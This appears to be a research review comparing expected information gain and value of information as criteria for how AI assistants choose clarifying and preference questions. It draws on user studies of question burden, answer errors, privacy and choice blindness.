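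EIG suits this task because the hidden tests cover the program's behaviour broadly. If two candidate programs give different outputs for the same input, at least one is wrong, and finding out which usually brings the asker closer to passing. Most questions here are therefore useful, unlike the one about eating in, which didn't help the assistant choose a lunch. The exception would be a question about an unusual input that the user will never need.

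Some of the improvement comes from catching ordinary bugs rather than clarifying the instructions, because each answer becomes a test that later programs must pass. Kobalczyk and colleagues point out that such tests can help even when the instructions were already clear.

The comparison also gives EIG five candidate questions and the model's own method only one. In the same paper's animal-guessing game, the researchers also let the model choose among five candidates by its own judgement. They scored its guesses by where the right animal ranked in a list of ten, with 10 points for first place. After ten questions, GPT-4o-mini averaged 6.8 with EIG, 6.6 with its own choice among five and 5.5 with a single candidate, so most of its improvement came from having several candidates. The older GPT-3.5 averaged 6.2, 5.1 and 4.9, so most of its improvement came from the EIG calculation.

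### Study questions and exam results

In *Which Questions Improve Learning the Most?*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2025) appear to find that EIG is unrelated to useful results. They studied questions a student might ask while reading a textbook, not clarifying questions. GPT-4o-mini played a learner who took an exam using only a set of these questions and their answers. The researchers measured a question's usefulness by averaging how much it raised the exam score by itself and how much the score fell when they removed it from the full set. The correlation between usefulness and EIG was −0.022, which is indistinguishable from zero.

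But the estimate of EIG was extremely crude. It compared the model's uncertainty about the first token of an answer (a word or part of a word) with its uncertainty about the second token after seeing the first. If the correct answer begins with "The", the model may be fairly sure of that word but have no idea which one follows. The score is then negative, even if the full answer would teach the learner a great deal, whereas real EIG can't be negative. The estimate also used one known answer instead of averaging over possible answers, and it didn't account for what the learner knew or what would be on the exam. The result is therefore good evidence against this estimate, but almost none against EIG itself.

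The experiment supports grading questions by their results. Eight volunteers solved exam problems with the help of questions that scored high on either simulated usefulness or EIG, but not both. They rated the first group 3.96 out of 5 for usefulness and the second 3.00. Simulated usefulness correlated moderately with the volunteers' ratings (0.32). However, the method requires having the exam in advance, and a developer seldom knows exactly what a user will do with an answer.

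### Who supplies the utility and the price?

The main difficulty with VoI is that someone must specify how good each result would be and how much the user's time is worth. The studies in this section set these values in very different ways. Rao and Daumé learned the utility from what people ask on forums. Dong and colleagues gave every correct diagnosis 10 points and every wrong one 0, although missing appendicitis is far more dangerous than mistaking constipation for irritable bowel syndrome.

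REVOIR bases its utility on a language model's ratings, which can underestimate the value of asking a question. While planning, the assistant has no reference answer to check its facts against, so it may rate a fluent but wrong answer highly, and the estimated gain from asking is then small. The estimated gain is also small when the ratings reward answers that cover every possible reading of the request.

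The best method can depend on the penalty for asking a question. For Llama-3.1-8B, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues subtracted a penalty for each question from the correctness score. When answers were final, REVOIR scored higher than the other question-asking methods if the penalty was above 0.008. But its smallest budget raised correctness by only 0.042 over answering at once, and used 1.94 questions. Answering at once is therefore better than REVOIR at any budget in the paper if the penalty is above about 0.022. The choice between asking and answering at once depends on whether a question bothers the user by more or less than about 2% of the value of a perfect answer, which nobody measured.

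Penalising every question equally is also unrealistic. Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to the first question as to the tenth, and describe this as a first approximation. Kobalczyk and colleagues include a penalty in their formula but set it to the same value for every question, even though working out a program's output takes more effort than confirming one. In their results for GPT-4o-mini on APPS, one open question chosen by EIG gave about the same accuracy as two yes/no questions. The open question is therefore better only if it takes the user less than twice the effort of a yes/no question. Without a penalty, maximising EIG would mean showing the user every candidate program and asking which is right, so the user would have to read them all.

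EIG avoids these problems only when the asker has already decided to ask and the candidate questions are equally easy to answer. To decide whether to ask at all, EIG needs a stopping threshold, which indirectly sets a penalty for asking. For the entropy-threshold assistant, the best threshold in tuning ranged from 0.25 to 0.85, depending on the model and on whether users could make corrections. In REIGN, 1 bit is worth 0.43 of a perfect answer because the list has five intents. With ten intents it would be worth 0.30, even though the user's time would be just as valuable. The penalty used in VoI may also be wrong, but it is stated in terms a user can understand and change.

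## Do these criteria work for learning a person's preferences?

Expected information gain (EIG) has worked well for learning preferences in several small studies. People using a robot found questions chosen using EIG easier than those chosen using volume removal. In another study, a program predicted people's choice of news articles better when the questions were chosen using EIG than when GPT-4 chose them. These results depend on a realistic model of how people choose and on the assumption that people have stable preferences. Learning a lot about someone's tastes also doesn't always lead to better recommendations.

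### What changes when the target is a preference

An asker usually can't list every possible preference and rule them out, as it can with objects in Twenty Questions. The amount a traveller would pay for a quiet room can be any number, and nobody can write down every possible taste in films. Askers therefore work with a sample of hypotheses, each of which is either a set of numbers for how much the person cares about each feature or a written description of the person. When the hypotheses are numbers on a scale, their entropy depends on the units, but the fall in entropy doesn't, so EIG, which measures the expected fall, still works.

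A person who slightly prefers one hotel may pick the other on a different day, so an answer rarely rules out a hypothesis completely. Some people have no view until somebody asks. Researchers also can't check the result against a hidden object, because nobody knows a real person's true weights. They instead test whether the asker can predict the person's later choices, or ask people whether they like how the asker uses what it learned.

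### The pairwise-choice model

Many preference questions ask a person to choose between two options, A and B. The usual model gives each option a score R, which adds up its features f, each multiplied by the weight w that the person puts on it:

R = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

The probability that the person picks A is then

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R_A − R_B)))

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. If the scores are equal, the person picks A half the time. If A scores 2 points higher, the person picks it 88% of the time. Errors therefore become rarer as the gap between the scores grows. In the Battleship experiments, by contrast, the assumed error rate was 10% for every question.

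The asker can estimate the EIG of a comparison as BED-LLM does, but with N sampled sets of weights instead of names. If pₙ is the probability that a person with the n-th set would pick A, and p̄ is the average of these probabilities, then

EIG = H₂(p̄) − (1/N) Σₙ H₂(pₙ)

### Options the person can't tell apart

Suppose a travel assistant assigns equal probability to a guest caring mostly about quiet and caring mostly about location. It offers a quieter hotel and a more central one. A guest who cares mostly about quiet scores the quieter hotel higher, and a guest who cares mostly about location scores the central one higher by the same gap. The table shows how EIG depends on that gap.

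| Gap between the scores | Chance that the guest picks the better hotel | Entropy of the answer (bits) | EIG (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 1 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 73% | 1 | 0.160 |
| 2 | 88% | 1 | 0.473 |
| 4 | 98% | 1 | 0.870 |

The assistant can't predict the answer in any row, so the entropy of the answer is always 1 bit. When the gap is 0.2, nearly all of that entropy comes from the guest's indecision. For example, one hotel might be one decibel quieter and the other ten metres closer to the station. The guest picks almost at random, so the assistant would need at least 121 such answers to learn as much as it expects to from one comparison with a gap of 4.

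EIG therefore gives higher scores to questions that people can answer with confidence, without any extra rule about difficulty. This is true only on average over the asker's belief about the person's preferences. A guest who cares equally about quiet and location would find even the last comparison hard.

Bıyık and colleagues also let people answer "about equal", and they add a number δ to the model for the smallest difference a person can notice. With δ = 1, the value they use, the model predicts that a person says "about equal" 46% of the time when the scores are the same and 4% of the time when they differ by 4. This option helps the asker recognize someone who doesn't care about a feature, because a single forced choice from that person looks the same as a real preference.

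The model can still be wrong about which questions people find hard. Two flights may differ in price, departure time, airline and number of stops. If the flights' total scores are far apart, the model treats the choice as easy, but the traveller has to weigh four things at once. Bıyık and colleagues tried subtracting a penalty from each question's score, with a smaller penalty when the options differ mainly in one feature. They tested this only with simulated users, so whether people find such questions easier is unknown.

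### Do people find these questions easier?

Bıyık and colleagues compared EIG with volume removal, which scores a question by the share of the belief its answer is expected to eliminate. They first tested both on 100 simulated users in each of four tasks, including driving a car and reaching past obstacles with a robot arm. In every task, the learned weights approached the true ones faster with EIG, whether or not users could answer "about equal". Users also gave fewer wrong answers with EIG, especially to the early questions.

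They then recruited 15 people for two of the simulations, driving a car and tossing objects into baskets, and 12 people for a real robot arm. Each person answered 30 questions about which of two movements they preferred. Each method chose 15 of the questions, and the order was random, so people didn't know which method had chosen a question. After each question, people rated how easy the choice was on a scale from 1 to 7 and said whether they could tell the options apart.

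People found the questions chosen by EIG easier in all three tasks. Volume removal produced several pairs that people couldn't tell apart, and EIG mostly avoided this. The difference was statistically significant in the two simulations. At the end of the simulations, people watched one movement from each method, based on what it had learned about their preferences, and preferred the one from EIG.

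This last result is the most useful because it shows that the easier questions also led to behaviour people liked more. But volume removal is a weak baseline, since it gives its highest score to a pair of identical options, so beating it doesn't show that EIG chooses better questions than a person or a language model would. The researchers also had people rank the features before the questions, to encourage consistent answers. Users who haven't thought about their priorities may answer less consistently.

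### Language models as interviewers

Robot studies can start from a short list of measurable features, such as speed and distance from obstacles. Preferences about news or ethics have no ready-made list, and early work with language models tried to do without one. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) introduced GATE, in which GPT-4 interviewed people for five minutes by asking yes-or-no questions, asking open questions, or inventing examples for them to judge. The prompt instructed GPT-4 to ask informative questions, but nobody calculated how informative they were.

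The study had 388 participants and covered which articles a person would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. After the interview, participants answered a set of test questions, and GPT-4 predicted their answers from the transcript. The main score was the probability GPT-4 assigned to the person's actual answer. Li and colleagues measured how much this probability had risen after each minute and took the area under the curve, which is larger when predictions improve early. This measure also roughly accounts for the effort of answering, because an open question that takes a minute to answer leaves less time for others.

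The study compared the interviews with asking people to write a paragraph about what they wanted. By the area measure, the interviews did better in 7 of 10 comparisons. Yes-or-no questions did better in all three subjects, although the study was too small to confirm this for the bread question. On a 7-point scale of mental demand, people generally rated the interviews no harder than writing a paragraph, and often easier.

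For email addresses, the written paragraphs made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than having no information about the person. This may be due to chance, but some people's rules also conflicted with their later judgements. One person wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" and then accepted an address ending in ".edu". An asker that treated the written rule as certain would have ruled out the right hypothesis.

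GATE shows that asking can be better than waiting for instructions, but it provides little evidence about EIG. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) added the EIG calculation in a method called OPEN. GPT-4 listed ten features of news articles, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranked them by likely importance. The program then created a large sample of imaginary readers, each with a weight for every feature. The weights varied more for the features GPT-4 had ranked higher, so EIG tended to favour questions about those features. GPT-4's guess about what matters to people in general therefore influenced what the program asked each person.

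Each question compared two kinds of article, each with two of the ten features, so there were 990 possible pairs. The program calculated their EIG and picked the pair with the highest, and GPT-4 turned it into an ordinary question with two example articles. After each answer, the program gave more weight to the imaginary readers who would probably have given that answer and drew a new sample that resembled them.

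Handa and colleagues tested OPEN and its rivals with 39 to 48 people per condition. People answered questions for five minutes and then chose between real newspaper articles in 15 pairs. The score was again an area under a curve, this time for the improvement in the share of choices predicted correctly. Four comparisons are useful here:

| What changed | What stayed the same | Better result |
|---|---|---|
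| EIG or GPT-4 chose the pairs | Predictions from the weights | EIG |
| The weights or GPT-4 predicted the choices | Questions chosen by EIG | The weights |
| GPT-4 asked open questions or pairwise ones | Predictions by GPT-4 | Open questions |
| People saw ordinary sentences or lists of features | Questions chosen by EIG | Ordinary sentences |

The comparison in the top row is the best evidence for EIG, because only the choice of questions differs. The next row shows again, as in the guessing games, that a language model can be given the right answers and still use them badly. When GPT-4 made the predictions, open questions did much better than the pairs, even those chosen using EIG. A free-text reply can cover several features at once, so some information is lost when people are restricted to two options to make the calculation possible. OPEN still had the best overall result, because its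 predictions from the weights more than made up for this loss.

People reported similar mental effort with every method, so the questions chosen by EIG weren't noticeably harder to answer than GPT-4's own. Some people who answered GPT-4's open questions complained that it repeated itself or seemed to follow its own agenda.

Handa and colleagues also had people rank the ten features. These rankings predicted people's choices worse than the weights OPEN had learned. They conclude that people's self-reports are a poor guide to their preferences. But the rankings did worse partly because a ranking leaves out how much more one feature matters than the next. OPEN's predictions also got worse when the program kept only the order of its weights.

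Both studies used GPT-4, which is now several generations old, and a current model would probably ask better questions on its own. The comparison between EIG and a language model's own choice of question needs repeating with current models and real people.

### Film tastes and the entropy of the answer

OPEN needs a fixed list of features, a requirement Choudhury and colleagues removed when they tested BED-LLM on film preferences. Each hypothesis was a paragraph describing what a person likes. They wrote 200 such profiles, and a language model played each person. The asker could ask five multiple-choice questions. After each answer, it recommended ten films, and the model playing the person rated each film from 1 to 5 according to the profile.

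BED-LLM's recommendations got higher ratings than those of a model simply prompted to write its next question. The advantage was clearest when the asker and the simulated user came from different model families. This is encouraging because a real user also differs from the model the asker uses to predict replies. The prompted model came closer to BED-LLM here than in Twenty Questions, probably because almost any sensible question about films reveals something about a person's taste.

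Choosing the question with the most unpredictable answer did no better than prompting, although the same shortcut had captured much of the benefit of expected information gain (EIG) in Twenty Questions. The results differ because knowing that the hidden animal is a dog settles the answers to most reasonable questions, whereas a hypothesis about a person, such as a paragraph on their taste in films, leaves most facts about them open.

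Choudhury and colleagues give the example of asking for a person's favourite ice cream flavour. The answer is hard to predict but reveals nothing about their taste in films. Like the earlier question about thrash and death metal, this question has a high-entropy answer but almost no EIG.

The experiment used simulated users, and how well they substitute for people depends on the subject. In the GATE study, Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 imitated people well when the task was to recommend articles or check email addresses, but not when it was to judge whether stealing bread was ethical. Films are closer to articles, so real users may well see an improvement too. The size of the improvement is less certain, because a model that reads a one-paragraph profile is likely to be more consistent than a person choosing something to watch.

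### Knowing every weight or recommending well

An asker that maximizes EIG about a person's weights tries to learn all of them, though it may need far less information to make a good recommendation. Suppose an assistant knows that a guest would pay between £60 and £200 extra for a quiet room, with every amount in that range equally likely. The only quiet hotel costs £40 more than the noisy one. Asking "Would you pay £130 extra for quiet?" has an EIG of 1 bit if the guest answers truthfully, but its value of information (VoI) is zero because the assistant should book the quiet hotel whatever the answer is.

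On the next trip, the quiet hotel might cost £130 more. The same answer would then decide the booking, and its VoI would be £17.50, because there is a 50% chance that the guest values quiet at more than £130, and in that case they gain £35 on average from the quiet room. Learning every weight therefore makes more sense for an assistant that will serve someone for years than for one that will book a single room.

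*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) applies similar reasoning to the comparisons that developers collect to train language models. People choose the better of two responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Many methods select pairs by D-optimality, which reduces the overall uncertainty about the reward model's weights, or G-optimality, which targets the pair whose score gap is least certain. Zhao and Jun argue that the reward model only needs to predict which response people prefer.

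Suppose the estimated gap for one pair is 3, give or take 2, and for another pair it is 0.2, give or take 0.5. The estimate for the pair with the gap of 3 is much less precise, but the whole range from 1 to 5 is above zero, so the winner is already clear. The range for the other pair runs from −0.3 to 0.7, and either response could win. Zhao and Jun's simpler method asks about the pair with the highest value of

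D − |estimated gap|

where D is the margin of error. The result is 2 − 3 = −1 for the pair with a clear winner and 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 for the close one, so the method asks about the close one.

They prove that this can save many questions. Suppose each comparison tests a single feature, and all the weights are 1 except one small weight ε. With d features, the number of questions grows, apart from logarithmic factors, in proportion to d/ε² for a method based on G-optimality and to d + 1/ε² for theirs. With ten features and a small weight of 0.1, these expressions equal 1,000 and 110. In tests on real preference data, their methods also needed fewer labels than existing methods.

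Zhao and Jun call near-ties informative, while Bıyık and colleagues designed their method to avoid them. The two positions are compatible because the goals differ. If the goal is to learn the weights, a near-tie provides little information, but if the goal is to name the winner of every pair, the near-ties are the only pairs left to settle. With a true gap of 0.1, people pick the better response 52.5% of the time, and distinguishing this from a coin toss takes roughly 1,500 answers. A developer might collect that many from a crowd, but an assistant can't get them from one user.

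To make a recommendation, an assistant rarely needs to know which of two nearly tied options a person prefers. Someone who barely prefers one hotel loses almost nothing by staying in the other. VoI weights each mistake by how much the person minds it, so it suits an assistant that has to choose one hotel. Zhao and Jun's criterion treats every wrongly predicted pair as equally bad, which suits a developer who needs a reward model that ranks responses correctly.

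Measures of success differ in the same way. In their simulations, Bıyık and colleagues measured how closely the learned weights matched the true ones. With people, they asked participants which of two movements was better. The film ratings also measure the quality of the recommendation rather than the description behind it. In REVOIR's household tasks, one assistant satisfied more preferences after two questions than another did after 22, so a long interview doesn't guarantee a good result.

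### Questions that people don't answer

EIG assumes that the person replies. Fukuda and Inoue (2026), in *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences*, drop this assumption for surveys that estimate what share of a population prefers each of several products. A question shows some of the products and asks which one the person would choose. A longer list can reveal more, but people are more likely to skip it. Fukuda and Inoue therefore multiply the two quantities:

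Effective EIG = probability of a reply × EIG if the person replies

The program learns from experience how likely people are to reply to a question with each length of list. Suppose it starts with the equivalent of one answered and one skipped question for each length. If people then answer 3 of 10 long questions and 9 of 10 short ones, the estimates are 4/12 = 33% and 10/12 = 83%. Multiplying EIG by these estimates gives an effective EIG of 0.17 bits for a long question with an EIG of 0.5 bits, and 0.25 bits for a short one with an EIG of 0.3 bits, so the program asks the short question.

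They tested this in a simulation with seven products and 100 questions:

| How the program chose its questions | Final squared error |
|---|---|
| Highest EIG | 0.01519 |
| At random | 0.01304 |
| Highest effective EIG, checking all 120 questions | 0.01192 |
| Highest effective EIG, checking about two-thirds of them | 0.01171 |

Ordinary EIG did worse than choosing at random, probably because it kept picking long questions that the simulated people skipped. The table gives no margins of error, and the researchers set how often the simulated people skipped questions, so the result shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

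The multiplication follows from the definition of EIG if silence counts as one more possible answer and reveals nothing. The belief then stays the same after silence, so only replies contribute to the average. But if people skip a question because they dislike every product on the list, the program learns something from the skip, and the formula underestimates the EIG. The formula also leaves out any harm from a skipped question beyond the wasted turn, though the user may give up on the assistant.

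### Is there a stable preference to find?

All of these methods treat an answer as a noisy report of a fixed preference. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how firmly people hold to their own choices. Fifty people picked the better response from each of a series of pairs of AI responses. After some choices, the next page showed the chosen response and asked for a reason. Four times per person, it instead showed the rejected response under a heading that said the person had selected it.

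People reported only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people reported none. Many defended the response they had rejected. One person chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected response for details missing from the one they had chosen. Psychologists call this choice blindness and had earlier found it with faces and moral and political opinions.

The experiment doesn't show that the original choices were random. Participants were judging unfamiliar text they had no stake in, and they couldn't see both responses when they gave their reasons. Some gave reasons that fitted their original choice, which suggests they remembered it without noticing the swap. People may hold preferences about their own holiday or dinner more firmly.

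The result gives a clearer reason for caution about confirmation questions. An assistant that misunderstands a reply might ask, "So you prefer the central hotel?" If the answer model assigns a high probability to people correcting such mistakes, a "yes" would count as strong evidence. But it is much weaker evidence if people often accept a choice they didn't make.

Answering can also change what a person prefers. Wu cites experiments in which people whose choice of face had been secretly swapped carried the false choice over into later decisions. In the GATE study, Li and colleagues tested for a similar effect by comparing the test answers of people who had talked to GPT-4 with those of people who had written a paragraph. The two groups answered alike, which makes a general shift unlikely, but a group comparison would miss individuals whose preferences shifted in opposite directions.

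An asker can allow for some instability by expecting more noise. In the hotel example with a gap of 4, suppose the guest answers at random a third of the time. The chance that they pick the better hotel falls from 98% to 82%, and EIG falls from 0.870 to 0.323 bits. This works only if the errors go in both directions. Wu also describes an experiment in which people choosing among four identical pairs of stockings picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. An assistant that always listed the quieter hotel last could mistake this habit for a preference for quiet, and would become more confident with every answer. Randomizing the order would prevent that particular error.

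A more general check is to repeat an earlier comparison with the options reversed. An asker that maximizes EIG will seldom do this. In the hotel example, only 0.13 bits of uncertainty remain after one answer with a gap of 4, so a repeat can't provide more than that. The value is this low because the calculation assumes the guest is consistent. Bıyık and colleagues show how to treat the amount of noise in a person's answers as another unknown. An asker that did this would have a reason to repeat a question, since it would also learn how far to trust the person's other answers.

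## When do people disagree with the scores?

People's judgments of which question narrows the possibilities more usually match expected information gain (EIG). Their preferences about which questions to answer differ from EIG more often, because they also care about effort, privacy, timing and whether the answer will change anything. A better model of utility, the burden of answering or likely answers can account for most of these concerns. Reassurance is the hardest to include, because a question can make people feel understood and also make them less careful.

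### Which question narrows the possibilities more?

Huang and colleagues compared EIG with a person's judgement on 200 pairs of questions from 111 games of Twenty Questions. Each pair contained a question one model had asked between the second and eighth turns and a question another model wrote from the same history. An annotator with graduate-level education picked the question they judged would better narrow the remaining possibilities. The annotator saw the list of candidate objects, the earlier questions and answers, and the two new questions in random order, but didn't know the hidden object, the scores or which model had written which question.

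The annotator picked the higher-scoring question in 153 pairs, or 76.5%, compared with 50% for random choices. As in the analysis of whole games, the score was normalized EIG, which is EIG divided by the remaining entropy. Both questions in a pair start from the same entropy, so dividing by it changes the gap between their scores but not which one is higher.

Agreement was 72.3% when the gap was below 0.05, 86.5% when it was between 0.05 and 0.10, and 81.3% when it was between 0.10 and 0.15. The annotator also rated their confidence in each choice from 1 to 3. Agreement was 86.5% at the highest confidence level and about 71% at each of the other two. These rates imply that about 10 of the 47 disagreements were on choices made with the highest confidence.

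The study had one annotator, so it doesn't show how often two people would agree, and 76.5% may be close to the most that any score could reach. The annotator also had the list of candidates, which removes a common reason for disagreement, since a real user and a model may have different possibilities in mind. Most importantly, the annotator didn't have to say which question they would rather be asked, so "Does its name begin with a letter from A to M?" could easily win the comparison even if they would rather not be asked it.

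### The questions people choose to ask

Psychologists have studied how people choose questions when they need the information themselves. In *Question Asking as Program Generation* (2017), Rothe and colleagues showed people partly revealed Battleship boards and asked them for a question that would help locate the hidden ships. Any question was allowed if it could be answered in one word. *Loose LIPS Sink Ships* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2024) calculated the EIG of 605 of these questions, asked by 40 people about 18 boards.

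Of the questions people asked, 97% were useful (EIG above zero), compared with 59% of GPT-4's, even after GPT-4 had seen examples of human questions. But people didn't maximize EIG. Their questions averaged 1.27 bits, while the best one scored 3.61. Asking for the location of a ship's top-left corner can score far above 1 bit because there are many possible answers. These ships were two to four squares long, so asking for a ship's length can score at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

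People may have failed to think of the best questions, or they may have wanted something besides information, and there is some evidence for both explanations. When a program picked the highest-scoring of five questions written by a model, its average score was close to the human average, so people may consider only a few candidates. *Question Asking as Program Generation* predicts people's questions from their EIG, length and type of answer, and notes that people generally prefer concise questions. *Loose LIPS Sink Ships* cites a 2023 study by Cheyette and colleagues, which found that people facing a demanding search prefer questions with simple answers that are easy to interpret.

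This preference for simple answers is weak evidence against using EIG to grade a language model's questions. A person who asks for the location of a ship's corner has to work out what the answer implies for the rest of the board. When a model asks a clarifying question, it works out the implications itself, and the user only has to reply. The effort of replying therefore matters more for clarifying questions, and these experiments didn't measure it.

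People also differ in when they ask questions. In the later two-player version of Battleship, Grand and colleagues found that some players alternated between questions and shots, while others asked several questions before their first shot. So a score that matched one player's habits would conflict with another's.

### How people respond in web search

Search engines provide much more data on the people who are asked the questions. Bing sometimes shows a pane with a clarifying question and a few answers to click on. *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020) studied 74.6 million of these panes. General questions such as "What would you like to know about …?" were common but got relatively few clicks. People clicked more when the search was highly ambiguous, as EIG would predict. They also clicked more when one assumed intent dominated, even though EIG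 is low in that case because the answer is easy to predict.

One likely explanation is that clicking an answer also runs a narrower search, which saves the user from typing it. Someone may therefore click on an answer that the search engine could have guessed. This makes the click rate an unreliable measure of how informative a question is.

*MIMICS* (2020), a public dataset from a major search engine, would allow a closer comparison. One part has several clarification panes for each of more than 60,000 searches, so researchers can compare how people respond to different questions about the same search. They could also use the split of clicks between the answers to calculate the entropy of the answer among people who clicked, which is an upper limit on EIG.

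*Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* (2024) examined which features of questions satisfy users. Specific questions satisfied users more than generic ones, and clarification helped most with short, ambiguous searches. A question's emotional tone and subjectivity also affected satisfaction, but EIG reflects these only if the answer model predicts that they will change the reply.

People are also more willing to answer when the question has a clear purpose. The survey *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) describes a study of online discussions, where people can reply hours or days later. Most clarifying questions there were meant to settle which of several meanings the original post had, and the original poster was very likely to answer them.

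### Poor questions and satisfaction

In *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues tested good and poor questions on 89 people doing web searches. In one task, people needed information about the city of Bellevue in Washington. The high-quality question was "Which Bellevue are you interested in?", with five places to choose from. A mid-quality question was whether they needed information about Bellevue in Nebraska. A low-quality one was what they would like to know about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York, and none of its answers suited someone interested in the Washington city.

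EIG would probably favour the same question. If the five places were equally likely, "Which Bellevue?" would have an EIG of 2.32 bits and the question about Nebraska would have 0.72. But people clicked about equally often at these two quality levels. Across all the tasks, they clicked on an answer about 63% of the times they saw a high-quality question, 66% for a mid-quality one and 26% for a low-quality one.

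The table shows how people rated their sessions afterwards. A session with more than two questions can count towards several rows.

| Questions in the session | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | Rated it helpful | Rated it unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.33 | 25% | 50% |
| Low quality, later low | 2.97 | 48% | 47% |
| Low quality, later high | 3.04 | 56% | 40% |
| High quality, later low | 3.28 | 64% | 27% |
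| High quality, later high | 3.33 | 65% | 27% |

Good questions made people more likely to call the search helpful, but satisfaction was no higher than without any questions. One reason may be that sessions with questions took longer, about two minutes compared with 67 seconds. People who got questions also saved more correct results, so some of the extra time was useful. The differences in satisfaction are only weak evidence, because they are at most 0.36 points and individual ratings varied by more than a point.

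The experiment probably makes good questions easier to recognize than they are in practice, because Zou and colleagues kept only questions that experts and pilot users had given the same quality label. This removed the cases on which people disagreed. *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2023), another large user study, found that high-quality questions improved both search performance and satisfaction, but that even mid-quality questions did harm, as did low-quality ones. A search engine without a high-quality question may therefore do better to ask nothing.

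### What makes a conversation tiring?

Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, scored the burden of each question from customer-service agents as 1 point, plus up to 1 more if it was hard to read and up to 1 more if it wasn't worth asking. An LLM judge set both additions. A question was worth asking if its answer was missing from the conversation, the agent couldn't look it up, the task required it and the user could supply it.

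Two professional annotators compared 120 pairs of conversations without knowing their costs. In half of the pairs, both conversations had the same number of questions. Excluding ties, the annotators found the higher-cost conversation more tiring 75.0% of the time. The part of the cost that comes from questions not worth asking predicted their choice almost as well by itself, at 73.6%. The number of words in the questions predicted it only 56.7% of the time, little better than chance.

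In the other half of the pairs, the number of questions differed. The annotators nearly always said that more questions were a greater burden (90.8%), but found the conversation with more questions more tiring overall only 62.5% of the time. A fixed penalty per question, which several value of information (VoI) methods in earlier sections use, therefore misses much of what tires people. But the annotators read conversations with simulated users. Someone waiting for a refund might react more strongly to an unnecessary question, or might not notice it.

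### Questions that don't affect the result

The simplest cause of disagreement is a question whose answer makes no difference to the user, such as "Eating in or taking away?" in the lunch example. VoI corrects this by giving the question a value of zero.

A question can also be unnecessary even when its answer matters. Suppose a shopping agent needs a jacket's price, which is listed on the product page. Asking the shopper may have a high EIG because the agent doesn't yet know the price, and a high VoI if the agent could otherwise only guess. The VoI falls to zero once the agent's possible actions include reading the page. If a developer leaves that action out, the agent will ask people for facts it could find itself.

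This may help explain a poor result for information gain in the customer-service study. Zhang and colleagues tested a rule that let agents ask a question only if its estimated information gain about the user's needs was high enough. With three GPT models and the same limit on the number of questions, the LLM judge rated the questions asked under the rule 8.8 points out of 100 less valuable than those the agents asked without it. The agents also scored 4.6 points lower on task completion for the same burden on the user. Errors in the model's estimates of information gain may also have contributed.

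Users sometimes wrongly dismiss a question that the score correctly rates as useful. A patient who asks about a cholesterol drug may not see why an assistant asks whether they drink grapefruit juice, although the juice can raise the level of some of these drugs in the blood. Changing the utility to match the patient's opinion would make the score worse. Instead, the assistant should explain why it is asking, and its answer model should allow for people skipping questions that seem irrelevant.

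### Questions that are hard to answer

An assistant may choose a question that divides the possibilities evenly, even if the user has to do some work to answer it. Suppose a travel assistant can ask "Is your budget per person per night above £60?" or "Is your total budget above £500?" It assigns a 50% probability to a "yes" to the first question and 30% to a "yes" to the second. If the user answers truthfully, the questions' EIGs are 1 bit and 0.881 bits, so the assistant asks about the budget per person per night.

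But the user may have only a total in mind and have to divide it by the number of people and nights. If 20% of users get this wrong, the EIG of the question that requires division falls to 0.278 bits. If only 2% get the total wrong, the EIG of the question about the total is still 0.75 bits. Using a separate error rate for each question therefore reverses the ranking. These error rates don't account for the effort of users who divide correctly, so the developer has to include that effort as a penalty.

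Real users make mistakes when they answer questions. *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020) had 53 people read product descriptions and answer a shopping system's questions. Between 12 and 17% of their answers were wrong, even after the researchers removed people who seemed to answer at random. At these error rates, a yes-or-no answer can provide at most 0.34 to 0.47 bits. In one part of the study, participants answered an average of 11.4 questions per product, but they were paid to take part, and some still stopped because they were tired or the questions seemed irrelevant.

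### Intrusive questions

Some questions are useful and easy to answer, but people don't want to answer them. Suppose an assistant is choosing a restaurant for a group and asks a guest, "Are you pregnant?", because pregnant women should avoid some foods. It could instead ask, "Is there anything you can't eat?", which doesn't require the guest to give a reason. If both questions always identify the right restaurant, they have the same VoI, and even a small penalty for lost privacy makes the assistant choose the less intrusive one.

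EIG may be higher for the intrusive question. If the hypotheses include the guest's reasons for avoiding a food, learning the reason counts as extra information even though the restaurant doesn't need it. Limiting the hypotheses to what the guest can eat removes this advantage.

The right penalty for an intrusive question is harder to set when no other question would help, and the user studies in this section don't quantify the harm of lost privacy. People may also object to trading privacy for a better result at all. A guest who considers her pregnancy private may not accept that a good enough dinner justifies asking about it. The developer can then forbid the question outright, as they would with a rubric.

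The assistant could also infer the answer from other things the user has said. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) analyses the choice between asking and inferring mathematically. People's preferences are often correlated, so an AI system can guess some of them from others and ask less. But these guesses are systematically biased, and asking reduces the bias. People with unusual preferences are likely to suffer most when the system guesses instead of asking.

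### Repeated questions

People dislike repeating themselves, but EIG can strongly favour asking a question again if the asker allows for mistakes in the earlier reply. Asking again has an EIG of zero only if the asker remembers that reply and treats it as certainly true.

In the lunch order with a 10% error rate, asking "Are you allergic to nuts?" had an EIG of 0.412 bits, and a "yes" raised the probability of an allergy to 75%. After that answer, the chance of hearing another "yes" is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 70%, so repeating the question has an EIG of 0.881 − 0.469 = 0.412 bits, exactly the same as asking it the first time.

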